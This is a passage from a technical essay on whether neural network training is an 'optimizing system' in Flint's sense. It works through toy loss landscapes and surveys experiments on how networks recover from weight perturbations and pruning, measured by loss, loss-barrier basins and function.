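The same switch is possible with mini-batch noise in training, which can count as a perturbation or as part of the system. If the system is descent on the full loss, every mini-batch disturbs it a little, and an ordinary run has withstood thousands of perturbations before any experimenter intervenes. If the noise is part of the system, an ordinary run contains no perturbations, and the weights may wander around a region of low loss without ever settling at a single point. Experimenters who report that a network "recovers"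 should therefore state which system they mean, since the target set differs.

### Defining optimization by the computation

Ngo also doubted that an optimizing system needs target states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state, because at any speed they will try to go faster. He suggested defining optimization as increasing some measure of how good a state is. Flint worried that this would make every system an optimizing system, because we can always invent a measure that rises along whatever path the system takes. Ngo answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the only measure that fits is one that rates all states equally. Flint agreed that the degree of optimization would then be zero, and came to think that a definition based on an ordering of states was possible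 if it included a suitable measure of the degree of optimization.

Training escapes much of this worry, because the engineer fixes the loss before the run starts.

Ngo's deeper objection was that we can't measure the size of a perturbation in an interesting way without already knowing which parts of the system do the optimizing. For example, a tiny physical change can switch off a powerful AI system, which then optimizes nothing. He preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by its outcomes. He first proposed that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards some goal using abstraction, but noted that this excludes evolution and probably needs broadening.

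It would also exclude plain gradient descent, which calculates the current slope and takes a step without comparing possible routes. A broader version could include programs that evaluate a loss and use the result to choose their next state. Unlike Flint's definition, this one could distinguish gradient descent on the bowl ½λθ², with a step size of 1/λ, from a program that only ever sets θ to zero. No change to θ will reveal a difference between them, but only the first calculates a slope.

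The computational definition has a drawback too. The square-root program performs the same calculation whether it starts at 1 or at 25, but from 25 its estimates grow until the program crashes. Under this definition, the program is optimizing even as its estimates move away from the square root. Flint's definition excludes that run because 25 lies outside the basin.

### Solvers that leave nothing to disturb

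Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, objected that Flint's definition requires optimization to happen over time. A program can minimize a convex function by deriving its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. For L(x) = (x − 3)², the slope is 2(x − 3), so the answer is 3. The program has no current estimate to perturb and no path along which to recover, yet it seems odd to deny that it optimizes. Wentworth pointed out that the usual statement of an optimization problem, which is to find the x that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, doesn't involve time either.

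Flint found the case fascinating and asked why the need for time was an objection at all. One defence is that many supposedly direct methods contain repeated approximation. The quadratic formula, for example, needs a square root, which computers often find step by step. Wentworth replied that the repetition then solves a subproblem whose target differs from that of the whole problem. A procedure that recovers whenever someone disturbs its square root calculation may still give a wrong final answer if someone changes a number elsewhere.

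Linear regression raises the objection in a case close to training. Its loss is bowl-shaped, so we can solve directly for the best weights. If the loss has only one lowest point, gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches the same weights. By Flint's definition, gradient descent is an optimizing system and the direct solver isn't, although both fit the data equally well. A supporter of the definition can reply that it classifies processes, not answers, but then a process can qualify very easily. If we run the direct solver repeatedly from the stored data, it replaces any overwritten weights on its next pass. That makes it an optimizing system, although its answer is no better than it was the first time.

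## The view that only a return to the same solution counts

If a program that just recomputes its answer counts as an optimizing system, one response is to require more than recovery. On this view, recovering a low loss is easy, and returning to one particular low-loss solution among many would be more informative. Suppose someone disturbs the weights severely, in several different ways, and training ends each time with the solution that an undisturbed run would have reached. Training then seems to have a more specific target than low loss.

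Nobody appears to have defended this view in full, but parts of it can be found in existing work. Taken to the extreme, Flint's measure of robustness and Shah's idea that a smaller target set means stronger optimization both favour a system that returns to a single state after almost any push.

The closest published work comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) measure two properties that philosophers have long associated with goal-directed behaviour. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a trajectory towards a goal after a perturbation. Their example is a homing torpedo that follows the sounds of passing whales, then turns back towards its target ship when the whales have gone. *Plasticity* is the tendency to find such a trajectory from different starting distances.

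A bacterium that swims at random will sometimes swim towards food, so Lee and McShea define persistence as how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards its goal after a perturbation. To measure plasticity, they compare the length of the entity's path with that of a perfectly goal-directed entity. They apply both measures to bacteria following a chemical gradient and a person following a heat gradient. They treat the results as matters of degree and set no threshold for goal-directedness.

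These measures require us to know the goal beforehand, such as where the food is. In training, people disagree about what the target is, so an experimenter has to run an undisturbed copy and see whether both copies end with the same solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) study the related question of whether training from a given point tends towards a specific loss basin. Their reasons are practical, since averaging the weights of two networks requires them to lie in the same basin, whereas someone combining the predictions of several networks would rather have them differ.

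### What "the same" can mean

In the strictest sense, the "same solution" means the same weights, and real networks easily fail this test. *Theory II* (2017) describes an experiment that added random noise to a trained network's weights, at one per cent of their average size, and then continued training for 400 passes through the data with exact gradients. The paper reports that four such runs did not converge to the same weights. But different weights can belong to equally good or even identical models, so it helps to distinguish three looser meanings.

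The loosest standard is *loss recovery*, which doesn't depend on where the weights end up. In *same-basin recovery*, the disturbed run ends with no loss barrier between it and the undisturbed run. In *same-function recovery*, the two runs end with models that give the same outputs, including on inputs unlike the training data.

To measure the barrier between two sets of weights θ and θ′, we draw a straight line between them and calculate the loss along it:

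B(θ, θ′) = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on the line. The first term is the loss at that position, and the other two subtract the loss we would find there if it changed linearly between the ends. For the square-root loss (x² − 2)², the line between √2 and −√2 passes through x = 0, where the loss is 4. The loss at both ends is zero, so the barrier is 4.

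This version of the formula comes from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. An earlier version subtracted the average of the two end losses. If the loss rises evenly from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the earlier version gives a barrier of ½ and the newer one zero. Both give the same barrier whenever the losses at the two ends are equal.

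According to Kwok and colleagues, a loss barrier on the line between two networks shows that they are in different convex basins. Concluding that two networks share a basin when there is no barrier requires extra assumptions, which Kwok and colleagues adopt, because a single line can miss areas of high loss elsewhere in the region.

### Why the order of the neurons matters

A network can also have a barrier between two copies of itself. Take a small network that computes

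v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x)

The network has two hidden neurons. Each multiplies the input x by its weight u, replaces a negative product with zero, and multiplies the result by its weight v. With u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and both v's equal to 1, the network outputs the absolute value of x. If we swap the two neurons, so that u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1, it computes the same function.

Halfway between these settings, however, both u's are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. Suppose the training targets are 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The loss is zero at both ends of the line and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1.

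Neurons can be exchanged in this way in every hidden layer, and a layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Entezari and colleagues therefore conjecture that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent would have no barriers between them if we first put their neurons into a suitable order. They prove this only for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. *Git Re-Basin*, which introduces three algorithms for matching up the neurons of two networks, argues that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once we allow for reordering, though it also presents a counterexample.

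If the conjecture is right, same-basin recovery is much less impressive when the experimenter may reorder the neurons before measuring the barrier. Two runs from unrelated random starting points would also pass, so passing after a perturbation wouldn't show that training had returned to its earlier solution. Without reordering, the test is stricter, but it can fail merely because the neurons were relabelled. Reporting the barrier with and without reordering would let readers see whether the solutions match only after reordering.

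### An example with two weights

Linear regression is simple enough to compare the grades by hand. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs x₁ and x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct output 2. The loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Both slopes equal w₁ + w₂ − 2, so gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount. If training starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

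Now someone adds (3, 1) to the weights, moving them to (4, 2). The model predicts 6 for the training example and the loss is 8. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach (2, 0), where their sum is 2 again. The loss has fully recovered to zero, but the model now predicts 2 instead of 1 for the input (1, 0), and 0 instead of 1 for (0, 1).

The push (3, 1) splits into (2, 2), which changes the sum of the weights, and (1, −1), which changes only their difference. The loss depends only on the sum, so training removes the first part, but there is no slope that would undo the second.

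All weight pairs that sum to 2 lie on a straight line where the loss is zero, so the barrier between (1, 1) and (2, 0) is zero. The run shows same-basin recovery without same-function recovery. By Lee and McShea's measure, it would even show persistence towards (1, 1), because every step brings the weights closer to that point, although they stop about 1.4 away from it.

Whether training returns to the same weights depends on the direction of the perturbation. If the experimenter had added (2, 2), training would have returned exactly to (1, 1). If they had added (1, −1), the loss would not have risen and the weights would not have moved afterwards, but the predictions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still have differed by 1 from the undisturbed model's.

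In larger models, gradient descent can leave more of a push uncorrected. In linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, it corrects the push in at most 100 independent directions and leaves it unchanged in at least 900. If the push is random noise of equal strength in every direction, at least nine-tenths of its squared length stays in the weights on average.

### The same example with weight decay

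*Weight decay* is a common addition to training that penalizes large weights. With a strength of 0.1, the loss becomes

½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½ · 0.1 · (w₁² + w₂²)

There is now only one minimum, where both weights equal 2/2.1, or about 0.95. The loss has a curvature of 2.1 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηλ, which is 0.79 along (1, 1) and 0.99 along (1, −1). A displacement therefore shrinks a hundredfold in about 20 steps along (1, 1) and about 460 steps along (1, −1).

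If someone adds (3, 1) to the weights at this minimum, the predictions change as follows.

| Steps after the push | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.90 | 3.95 |
| 20 | 1.94 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.32 |
| 460 | 1.90 | 0.96 |
| Undisturbed run | 1.90 | 0.95 |

After 20 steps the model fits its training example slightly better than the undisturbed model does, so someone who checked only that fit would conclude that it had recovered. But its prediction for (1, 0) is still almost twice the old one. By step 460 the model has fully returned to the same function. A report on whether a network returned to the same function should therefore include how long training continued after the push.

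### Same function, different basin

A network can recover the same function without meeting every other grade of recovery. Suppose the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has reached (1, 1) and a perturbation moves its weights to (3, 0). With a step size of 0.1, training then ends near (3.00, 0.33). The product is 1 again, so the network gives its original output for every input. But halfway along the straight line back to (1, 1), the product is about 1.33, which gives a loss barrier of about 0.056.

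This happens because we can multiply a by any nonzero number and divide b by it without changing the function. Unlike the exchange of neurons, this is a *continuous symmetry*, because the number can vary smoothly. It can create very high barriers. The settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both reproduce the input exactly, but the loss midway between them is about 300. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, derive examples in which the barrier between two minima has no upper limit.

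Entezari and colleagues do not consider rescaling because stochastic gradient descent tends to produce balanced weights. That is reasonable for ordinary runs, but a perturbation can unbalance the weights, and plain gradient descent hardly corrects this. In the two-weight network, a² − b² stays almost constant when the steps are small.

The opposite mismatch, one basin with several functions, also occurs outside linear regression. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) examines ensembles, which are groups of networks that make predictions together and usually come from different basins. Restricting the members to one basin made the ensembles worse, but the paper reports that the gap could be reduced by *distillation*, which here means training the members to take on what networks in other basins had learned. An ensemble gains nothing from members that all give the same outputs, so a single basin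 must contain networks that behave differently.

The LessWrong post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* makes a related argument from *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. It cites work on networks that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. These networks began to build the general method almost from the start of training, while memorization still determined nearly all of their output. The post concludes that what looks like one basin may involve more than one algorithm.

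A reader objected that points in the same basin must by definition implement the same algorithm, so such a network passes through dozens of basins. The disagreement is largely about what "basin" means. Under the barrier definition, (1, 1) and (2, 0) in the regression example share a basin but give different predictions. If the post is right about grokking, a push early in training might also destroy much of the partly learned general method without lastingly changing the training loss.

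Which grade of sameness to use depends on what we want to know. People who plan to average weights need to know whether a loss barrier separates the solutions, and those who want to know how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs need to compare functions. Comparing functions also requires choosing test inputs, because nobody can try them all.

### Returning to the only solution there is

With weight decay, the regression loss has a single minimum, and training returns to it after any push. Given enough steps, it passes even the strictest grade. But we could predict this from the factors 0.79 and 0.99 before disturbing the weights. A return to the same solution is therefore not enough to show that a process is optimizing in a more interesting sense than a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

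Philosophers of biology have had the same problem, which Lee and McShea call "overbreadth". A definition of goal-directedness is too broad if it includes too many systems, and the standard example is a ball in a bowl. Ernest Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. Ernst Mayr distinguished behaviour that follows from natural laws alone, like the ball's, from behaviour that follows an internal program.

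Neither distinction helps much with training. Gradient descent on a computer literally follows an internal program, so Mayr's distinction would group it with the torpedo, but also with a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. Nagel's distinction depends on what we count as a part. The weights and the code that calculates the slopes do respond to each other, but this is as true of the one-weight bowl as of a large network.

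A defender of the stricter standard can answer that it gives the right result here, because the regression loss with weight decay has a specific target and the process tends towards it. On this reading, the standard tests whether a specific target exists and leaves open whether reaching it is difficult or surprising. This position is sensible, but it accepts simple attractors as optimizers, as Dovetail does in *Defining optimization*, so it can't also be a reply to people who call recovery trivial.

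### A tree that grows back differently

Flint's tree raises the opposite problem. *The ground of optimization* describes a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, that contains soil, air and a single tree. Almost all possible arrangements of the region's atoms are just a hazy gas. The target set consists of the arrangements with a fully grown tree. There are many of these, because the branches can divide in different ways and the leaves can sprout in different places, but they are still a tiny fraction of the total.

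After someone cuts off a branch or even the whole trunk, the tree still grows towards one of these arrangements, though probably a different one. The more severe the damage, the clearer it is that the tree doesn't return to the same solution. If the tree is an optimizing system, then optimizing systems don't have to return to the same solution.

Flint's example of a person trying to make money has no final state to return to. He notes that a bank balance has no upper bound, so the target is a continuing gradient, not a fixed point. If the person lost their job and earned the same income from another one, few people would say they had stopped pursuing money. The biologist E. S. Russell allowed for such changes in his list of the features of goal-directed activity, which appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. He wrote that the same goal may be reached in different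 ways and that "the end-state is more constant than the method".

The tree's end state is constant only if we describe it as "full-grown" and ignore the positions of the branches. We make a similar choice with networks when we ignore the order of the neurons, or ignore the weights altogether and compare outputs. The coarser the description, the more runs count as having returned. The coarsest description is the loss alone, which makes the stricter standard the same as loss recovery.

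A better test is to ask which of a system's properties come back, rather than whether it returns to the same state. The tree regains its size but not its shape, so its target includes size but not shape. In the regression without weight decay, the sum of the weights comes back after every push, but their difference never does. The target is therefore the line where the sum is 2, and the point (1, 1) has no special status. A failure to return to the same solution then helps identify the target and doesn't count against optimization.

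### Larger and more varied pushes

One might try to remove both problems by requiring a return after large, structured perturbations. A structured perturbation follows a pattern, such as setting a whole group of weights to zero, unlike random noise.

Large pushes remove one kind of false success. If someone adds (0.01, −0.01) to the weights in the regression without weight decay, the prediction for (1, 0) stays off by 0.01 after training. Most experimenters would call that the same function, although training has corrected nothing. With a push of (1, −1), the prediction stays off by 1, and the failure is obvious. Patterned changes to the weights also help, because they can reach states that noise practically never does, such as the saddle point of the two-weight network.

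But these demands don't exclude the bowl. With weight decay, a push ten times as large along (1, −1) takes only about 230 more steps to shrink to the same size. The pattern of the push doesn't matter either, because any change to the two weights is a combination of the same two directions. We could make the regression fail by including changes to the program itself, such as reversing the sign of the update. But then every other training program would fail too, so the test wouldn't distinguish the simple cases from the interesting ones.

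Larger pushes make the problem worse in the case of the tree, because a tree cut at the base grows back least like it was before. A coarser description can count the regrowth as a return to the same state, but the size of the push doesn't tell us which description to choose.

Whether a push is large also depends on the landscape. The tilted loss (x² − 2)² + x has its lower minimum near −1.47, and the top of the hill between its two minima is near 0.13. If the steps are small, a push of 1.5 to the right leaves the weight just short of the top, and it rolls back to the lower minimum. A push of 1.7 to the right takes it over the hill into the higher minimum, but after an equal push to the left it returns to the lower one. A return to the same solution after many such pushes therefore shows how far that solution's basin of attraction extends in the directions tried. Loss recovery alone can't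 provide this information when the loss has several minima, though when there is only one, we could have worked it out from the formula.

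## Where training ends up after random noise or pruning

Experimenters find out where a perturbed network ends up by comparing it with an unperturbed copy. But two copies can end far apart even without a perturbation, because training normally shows each one the examples in a different random order. Attributing the whole difference to the perturbation would therefore overestimate its effect.

### Copies that see the data in a different order

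Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how far this ordinary randomness separates two runs. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random order of examples and random alterations of the pictures. They then measured test error, the share of unfamiliar pictures a network misclassifies, at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Their barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is below 2 percentage points, they call the network *stable* at step k.

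Of the five networks they tested, only the smallest, which classifies handwritten digits, was stable when they made the copies before the first step. For the other four, the error on the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, although the copies had started from identical weights and both classified well.

All four became stable if they trained for a while before the copying. An epoch is one pass through the training data. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection.

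| Network | Training data | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the points tried.

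The networks became stable when they were still far from fully trained. At step 2,000, ResNet-20 misclassified about 25 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 8.3 per cent at the end, and its weights were closer to their starting values than to their final ones. The copies also ended with different weights. The final distance between two ResNet-20 copies made at step 2,000 was more than half the distance the network covers in an entire run. Two networks can therefore end far apart with no barrier between them.

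In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a shortage of time does not explain why late copies end together. Late copies have fewer steps in which to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues trained every copy for the length of a full run, with the learning-rate schedule reset to its beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

Mini-batch noise is a poor way to study single perturbations, though. The experimenter controls neither its size nor its direction, and it never stops, so we can't isolate the effect of any one perturbation.

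### Shuffled weights, changed signs and added noise

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) changed the weights directly. They used ResNet-20 networks from which they had already removed many weights by *iterative magnitude pruning*, because damage shows up more clearly in the final accuracy of such sparse networks.

1. Train the full network for a small number of steps and save its weights. This saved state is the *rewind point*.
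2. Train on to the end.
3. Delete the 20 per cent of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their values at the rewind point and train to the end again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network is as sparse as required.

Eight rounds leave about 17 per cent of the weights, and twelve leave about 7 per cent. The procedure comes from research on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the conjecture that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone. Step 4 matters most for the question of recovery, because training resumes from an early checkpoint with some weights missing rather than from the newly pruned finished network.

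Frankle, Schwab and Morcos perturbed the sparse networks at a rewind point of 500 or 2,000 steps, trained them to the end and measured their accuracy. They compared this with the accuracy of the same sparse networks trained from their original random weights, which is lower. A perturbation that reduced accuracy to that level had removed the whole benefit of the first 500 or 2,000 steps.

Shuffling the weights, either across the whole network or within each layer, removed the benefit of the first 500 training steps. Combining the weights' signs from step 500 with their initial sizes also removed it, but using the sizes from step 500 with the initial signs kept part of it.

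Random noise did less harm, and the networks withstood more of it later in training. Noise is measured here in units of the spread of a layer's weights at random initialization. At step 500, the benefit disappeared once the noise exceeded a level between half a unit and one unit. At step 2,000, the networks were robust to one unit and kept some of the benefit at two.

Across all the disturbances, larger changes to the weights went with lower final accuracy (the correlation was about −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000). But the size of the change did not fully explain the results. The mixtures of old and new signs and sizes changed the weights by similar amounts and led to quite different accuracies.

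These experiments test whether accuracy recovers, so a network could pass by reaching an equally good solution somewhere else.

### A single changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues examined where the disturbed runs end, using a procedure they call spawn-and-perturb. They train a network up to some time t, make two copies, push one of them once, and train both to the end. Unlike in the experiments with different data orders, both copies see the same mini-batches, altered in the same way, and the computation is deterministic. Without a push, the copies end with exactly the same weights, so any difference at the end comes from the push.

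The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A *batch perturbation* follows the gradient of the loss on one randomly drawn mini-batch, so it resembles an extra training step. A *Gaussian perturbation* is random noise spread over all directions. Both were scaled relative to the network's initial weights, so a 1 per cent perturbation is about a hundredth as long as the vector of those weights.

In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, a length chosen so that the perturbed networks would reach an average training loss below 0.15. In the standard setting, the average loss was 0.13 and test accuracy was about 89 per cent, and both varied little with the size or timing of the perturbation. Loss recovery was thus part of the design, and the open question was whether the perturbed network ended in the same basin.

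A network perturbed at the start of training usually did not end up in the same region as the unperturbed one. A batch perturbation of 0.01 per cent was enough to produce a large barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues then applied a perturbation of that scale to fewer and fewer weights, and the barrier still appeared when they changed only one. That change was far smaller than the differences that arise when ordinary hardware repeats the same calculation.

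This sensitivity faded quickly. The same pushes caused much smaller barriers if they came after 125 steps, only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large pushes, at 10 per cent of the initial weights, caused any barrier.

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² behaves similarly and is small enough to follow by hand. If both weights again start at one millionth and the step size is 0.1, training takes them to (1, 1). If we first subtract two millionths from each weight, training takes them to (−1, −1) instead. The product ab is 1 in both cases, so the two trained networks give the same outputs. But there is a barrier between them, because at the halfway point both weights are zero and the loss is ½.

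After 120 steps, the undisturbed network's weights have grown to about 0.09. Sending it to (−1, −1) at that point would require subtracting more than 0.09 from each weight, over 90,000 times the smallest amount that works at the start.

In this example, the gap between the two runs grows by about 10 per cent at every step until the weights approach their final values. Dynamical systems theory predicts such exponential growth for small disturbances in general, if the effect of each step can be treated as linear. Kwok and colleagues looked for it in ResNet-20, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. They leave the mechanism open.

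The direction of the perturbation also mattered. The networks withstood Gaussian noise better than a batch perturbation of equal size, though at initialization both led to high barriers. Kwok and colleagues point out that a result about mini-batch noise may therefore not carry over to other kinds of perturbation.

They also varied the training recipe. Lengthening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises slowly, tenfold made the networks less sensitive to perturbation, as did making them wider with fewer layers. Even the two changes together did not remove the barriers that followed a perturbation at initialization. The conclusions about batch size and weight decay in the main text contradict those in the appendix, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

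### Whether the neurons only changed places

The barriers might have arisen only because the perturbation changed the order of the neurons. To test this, Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm that reorders the neurons of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to those of the other. The barriers did not shrink.

They conclude that the perturbations probably caused real differences in what the networks compute. The same kind of algorithm lowers barriers between networks that started from different random weights, so they argue that it should have lowered them here too if the neurons had only changed places. They also found that the networks' internal responses to the same pictures differed more when the barrier was higher.

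But a failed search is weak evidence that no suitable reordering exists. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that finding the best reordering is computationally intractable, so the available algorithms only approximate it. They do not count a failed search as evidence for or against the existence of a good reordering. *The Butterfly Effect*, which shares an author with their paper, is more confident, but it also acknowledges that a better method might succeed.

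If the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is right, a suitable reordering of the hidden units should exist for these pairs too, and a network perturbed early in training would end up in a copy of its old basin with the hidden units reordered.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish two claims that earlier work had treated as one. The weaker claim is that for every pair of networks, some reordering removes the barrier between them. The stronger claim is that reordering each network once can remove the barriers between all of them. They find that existing experiments support only the weaker claim, and that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider. If only the weaker claim holds, someone who disturbs a network in ten different ways may need a new reordering for each comparison, and can't infer that all ten runs ended in the same basin.

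Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal responses, probably because they handle individual pictures differently. In these experiments too, networks returned to the same basin without recovering the same function.

### Fine-tuned language models

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues perturbed the larger models during *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a new task.

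Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was very stable for a ResNet-50 already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories. After pushes of up to 1 per cent, the barriers between the two copies were zero to two decimal places, so the copies stayed in one basin. However, their weights did not return to the same values. When the push came at the very start of fine-tuning, the copies ended 39.4 apart after a push of 0.001 per cent and 40.4 apart after a push of 1 per cent, so the distance hardly depended on the size of the push.

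BERT, a 2018 language model, was less predictable. The researchers took versions that had completed 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training and fine-tuned them on five tasks, such as judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Earlier pushes caused larger barriers, as with ResNet-20, but more pre-training did not consistently make the model more stable. On two tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

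They found the same when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They started from checkpoints that had processed 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and the later checkpoints led to higher barriers. Each of these results is an average of only two runs. Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pre-training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle.

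A single run of ResNet-20 becomes steadily harder to divert as it trains, but given these results, we can't assume that a more heavily trained model is always harder to divert. We also can't infer from them how a perturbation in the middle of pre-training would affect a large language model, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal.

### Where pruned networks end

Pruning is a more structured disturbance than random noise because it removes weights in a pattern. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied where training ends after each round of iterative magnitude pruning. They measured the error barrier between each round's finished network and the next round's, which has 20 per cent fewer weights.

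The answer depended on the rewind point.

| Network and data | Steps in a full run | Rewind points that failed | Rewind point that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62,400 | 0 and 250 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15,970 | 0 and 1,250 | 5,000 |

With the rewind points that worked, the sparse networks were as accurate as the full network, within the usual variation between runs, and successive networks had no barrier between them. With the others, neither was true. On ImageNet, the learning-rate warm-up also lasted 5,000 steps, so we can't tell from three rewind points whether the network needed that much training or only needed the warm-up to be over.

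Paul and colleagues found that, at high sparsity, networks from successive rounds of pruning had no barrier between them if and only if both were fully accurate. In contrast, copies of the unpruned networks studied by Frankle and colleagues could reach normal accuracy in basins with high barriers between them. This is probably because a full network has many good solutions, so it can end in another basin without losing accuracy. Paul and colleagues give this explanation for why, after the first round of pruning, the smaller network sometimes matched the full one in accuracy despite a barrier between them. With 80 per cent of its weights left, it still had many good solutions.

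Very sparse networks have fewer weight settings that reach a low training loss. In the earlier experiments by Frankle and colleagues, the standard versions of the four larger networks ended 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full networks when they were heavily pruned and rewound to step 0. With later rewind points, sparse versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 could fit their training data perfectly. A recovered loss is therefore better evidence of where training ended in a sparse network than in a full one.

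Paul and colleagues also mapped the error around their solutions. In the early rounds, deleting a trained network's smallest weights left it inside the surrounding region of low error. In later rounds, deleting them moved the network outside that region, but the next trained network was inside it again. In the last rounds, both the pruned network and the next trained one were outside, and pruning failed.

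In the middle case, training started from the early checkpoint with the same weights deleted, rather than from the damaged network, so this is not a case of a network recovering from damage. That checkpoint had not yet reached the region of low error. The experiment shows that training reached the same region from two starting points, the checkpoint with and without those weights.

This is still informative, because Flint's idea of a basin of attraction requires a wide range of starting points. Paul and colleagues tested how much the pattern of the deletion mattered by replacing it with a random perturbation of the same length at the rewind point. At the levels where pruning worked, the randomly perturbed networks also ended with no barrier between them and the unperturbed one. For perturbations of this size, then, pruning was no harder to withstand than random noise.

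Several such steps can add up to a change of basin. On ImageNet, there was no barrier between any two successive accurate networks, but there was one between the first and the last. This can happen in a curved valley, where a straight line between neighboring points stays in the valley but a straight line between the two ends crosses a hill. Someone who tests a network with one small perturbation at a time could therefore report a return to the same basin every time, even though the network ends up in a different basin from the one it started in.

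Training can restore a network's performance while rearranging its internals. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) pruned small networks that evaluate logical formulas, in which one can read off the pattern each neuron has learned. In one run, deleting three-quarters of the weights lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725. Resetting the surviving weights to their initial values and retraining them raised it to 0.963.

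The retrained networks often rebuilt the same kinds of pattern on different neurons. In the example run, one pattern moved during retraining from a neuron that carried three others to one that carried fewer. Reordering the neurons can't undo this, because reordering moves each neuron along with all its patterns. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that their networks are tiny, and it's an open question whether large ones behave the same way.

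### Coming back or never having left

Kosoy's objection to Flint implies that, in the spawn-and-perturb experiments, a perturbed copy that ends in the target set was in the basin of attraction all along. It can only have left and re-entered some other region, such as the loss basin. To show that it left and re-entered the loss basin, an experimenter has to find a loss barrier between the two copies at some point after the perturbation and no barrier at the end.

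A rise in the loss does not show that a perturbation moved the network out of the region where it started. If that region is bowl-shaped, pushing the weights up the side raises the loss a great deal without putting a barrier between them and the bottom. When the loss falls again, the network has come back down the side of the same bowl.

Most of the experiments point to this second possibility. Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier between their copies after every epoch for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Unpruned networks that ended without a barrier generally had none at any earlier epoch either, even as the copies moved a long way through the landscape.

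Kwok and colleagues report that the barriers were negligible at the moment of perturbation and grew as training went on. After an early perturbation, the perturbed and unperturbed copies therefore separate during later training rather than landing in different basins at once. When a small perturbation late in training leaves no barrier at the end, the simplest explanation is that the perturbed copy stayed in the same basin throughout.

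A late push also leaves the network little opportunity to move away. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the learning rate climbs for the first 500 steps and then declines steadily. If it starts and ends at zero, only about a quarter of the total learning rate, summed over all steps, remains after a push halfway through the run. We can't conclude from such a result alone that the landscape would have brought the network back if it had moved farther.

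This objection doesn't apply to the sharp drop in sensitivity at the beginning. The first 125 steps account for only about 0.1 per cent of the summed learning rate, so networks pushed at step 125 had almost as much opportunity to diverge as those pushed at step 0. The network's state must have changed in those few steps. For later pushes, one could use Frankle and colleagues' control for data order and train both copies for a full run with the schedule reset.

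The clearest case of two networks separating and then rejoining comes from a heavily pruned VGG-16. Frankle and colleagues rewound it to step 1,000, made two copies and trained them with different data orders. A barrier soon rose between the copies, then gradually shrank and was gone by the end of training. When they rewound to step 500 instead, the barrier also rose and shrank but did not vanish.

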